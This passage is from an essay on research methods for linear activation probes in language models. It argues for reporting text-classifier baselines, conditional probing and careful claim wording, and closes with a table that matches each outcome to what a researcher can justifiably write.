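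A probe's scores at early layers can suggest how well a text baseline will do before anyone trains one. The words themselves are easiest to read at these layers, so if a probe does well there, a word-count classifier probably will too. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) tested probes for social bias on GPT-2 Small and BERT-base. On one kind of data, the AUROC was close to 1 at every layer, including the earliest. On mixed data, the best layer was the first or second in five of eight combinations of model and type of bias, which the paper attributes to marker words in the text.

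More test prompts make a small gain measurable, but harder prompts help more. They should be hard because the label can't be predicted from the wording, as in matched pairs. Keeping only the prompts that the text baseline got wrong would make the comparison unfair, because the baseline scores 0% on them by construction and even a coin flip would show a gain of 50 points.

### Add the activations to the text

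An activation probe can score the same as a text baseline even if the activations add something to the text, which is why conditional probing trains a classifier on both inputs. A paper should therefore report scores for text alone, activations alone and both together.

In the invented test, both classifiers were wrong on 25 prompts. A rule that always picked the correct classifier when the two disagreed would be right on the other 475, or 95%. Those 475 include the 25 prompts that only the text baseline got right, which a researcher who looked only at the 4-point gain would overlook.

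With only a few hundred training prompts, a single classifier trained on thousands of word counts and thousands of activations will overfit. A safer method is to train one classifier on the word counts and another on the activations, then combine their scores with a logistic regression, which has only two weights and an offset to fit. The regression must be trained on scores from prompts that were not used to train either classifier. Otherwise, it would give too much weight to a probe that merely fits its own training labels.

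If adding a probe to the text baseline improves performance, the improvement may come from averaging two classifiers that make different errors, as may also be true of the combined monitors that McKenzie and colleagues tested. Before claiming that the activations contribute something the text baseline lacks, a researcher should compare this combination with the text baseline plus a second text classifier of similar strength.

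### Where papers put the text baseline

Kazei and Tsatsos both report the gain over text baselines in their abstracts, and include the weak results alongside the strong ones. Someone who reads only the abstracts still learns that Llama's gain in predicting refusals on ConfabQA was within the variation between folds, and that the advantage on XSTest shrank on other prompts.

Other papers put the comparison in an appendix. Baez and colleagues report the probes' scores in the main text but leave the TF-IDF scores to an appendix, without intervals for the differences. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) also uses an appendix to compare its probes, which predict how important each step of a model's reasoning is, with a regression on surface features. The probes scored much higher, so some of the paper's best evidence is outside the main text. However,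 a regression on chosen features is a weaker baseline than a classifier that uses all the words.

Nguyen and colleagues compared their probes for evaluation awareness with random directions and with simple rules such as prompt length, but not with a trained text classifier. Devbunova's study of benchmark format reports no text classifier. Readers therefore cannot calculate the probes' gain over a trained text classifier from either paper.

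No survey appears to have counted how often probing papers include a text baseline. Kazei writes that the literature "most often omits this control", but he gives no figures, so his claim is an informed impression. Tsatsos recommends a text baseline alongside every probe, on the same test and on at least one dataset from outside the training distribution.

A complete result for the invented test can be reported in two sentences, which might read: "On 500 unrelated prompts from sources absent from training, the probe was correct on 90.0%, and the best text classifier, chosen on training data, was correct on 86.0%. The gain was 4.0 points (95% interval 0.7 to 7.3), with 45 prompts that only the probe classified correctly and 25 that only the text classifier did." The same paragraph should also include the text classifier's name, its input text and the number of training labels.

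### Matching the wording to the result

A single word, such as "knows", can overstate a carefully measured gain. The claim should name the baseline that the probe beat, because a gain over word counts doesn't show how a stronger text baseline would perform.

Steering needs particular care. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports that an apparent causal law relating steering to model size was an artefact of the intervention's units and an arbitrary operating point. Researchers can guard against this by scaling each intervention relative to the typical length of an activation vector and reporting results at several strengths, as Kazei did.

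In the table, a gain means one whose interval excludes zero on held-out sources.

| Outcome | What the researcher can write | Condition or remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Tie with word counts | "A linear classifier can decode the label from the activations. This dataset gives no evidence that they reflect more than the words." | The model may still represent the concept. A wide interval is not a tie. |
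| Gain over word counts only | "The label is easier for a linear classifier to extract from the activations than from word counts." | Word order, word meanings or general knowledge may explain the gain. |
| Gain over strong readers, such as language models fine-tuned on the same labels | "The probe predicts the label better than these named readers do from the same text." | A better reader might catch up. A claim about the concept also needs texts in which the usual cues point the wrong way. |
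| Gain over probes on other models | "The model's own activations predict its behaviour better than other models' activations do, which is evidence of privileged information." | The label must be the model's own behaviour, and the other models' successes must not be correlated with it in the test. |
| Gain over text plus a steering effect | "The activations improve on this text baseline, and changing them along the probe's direction changes the model's output." | The effect must exceed those of random directions and of a matching text edit. It doesn't show what the direction represents. |
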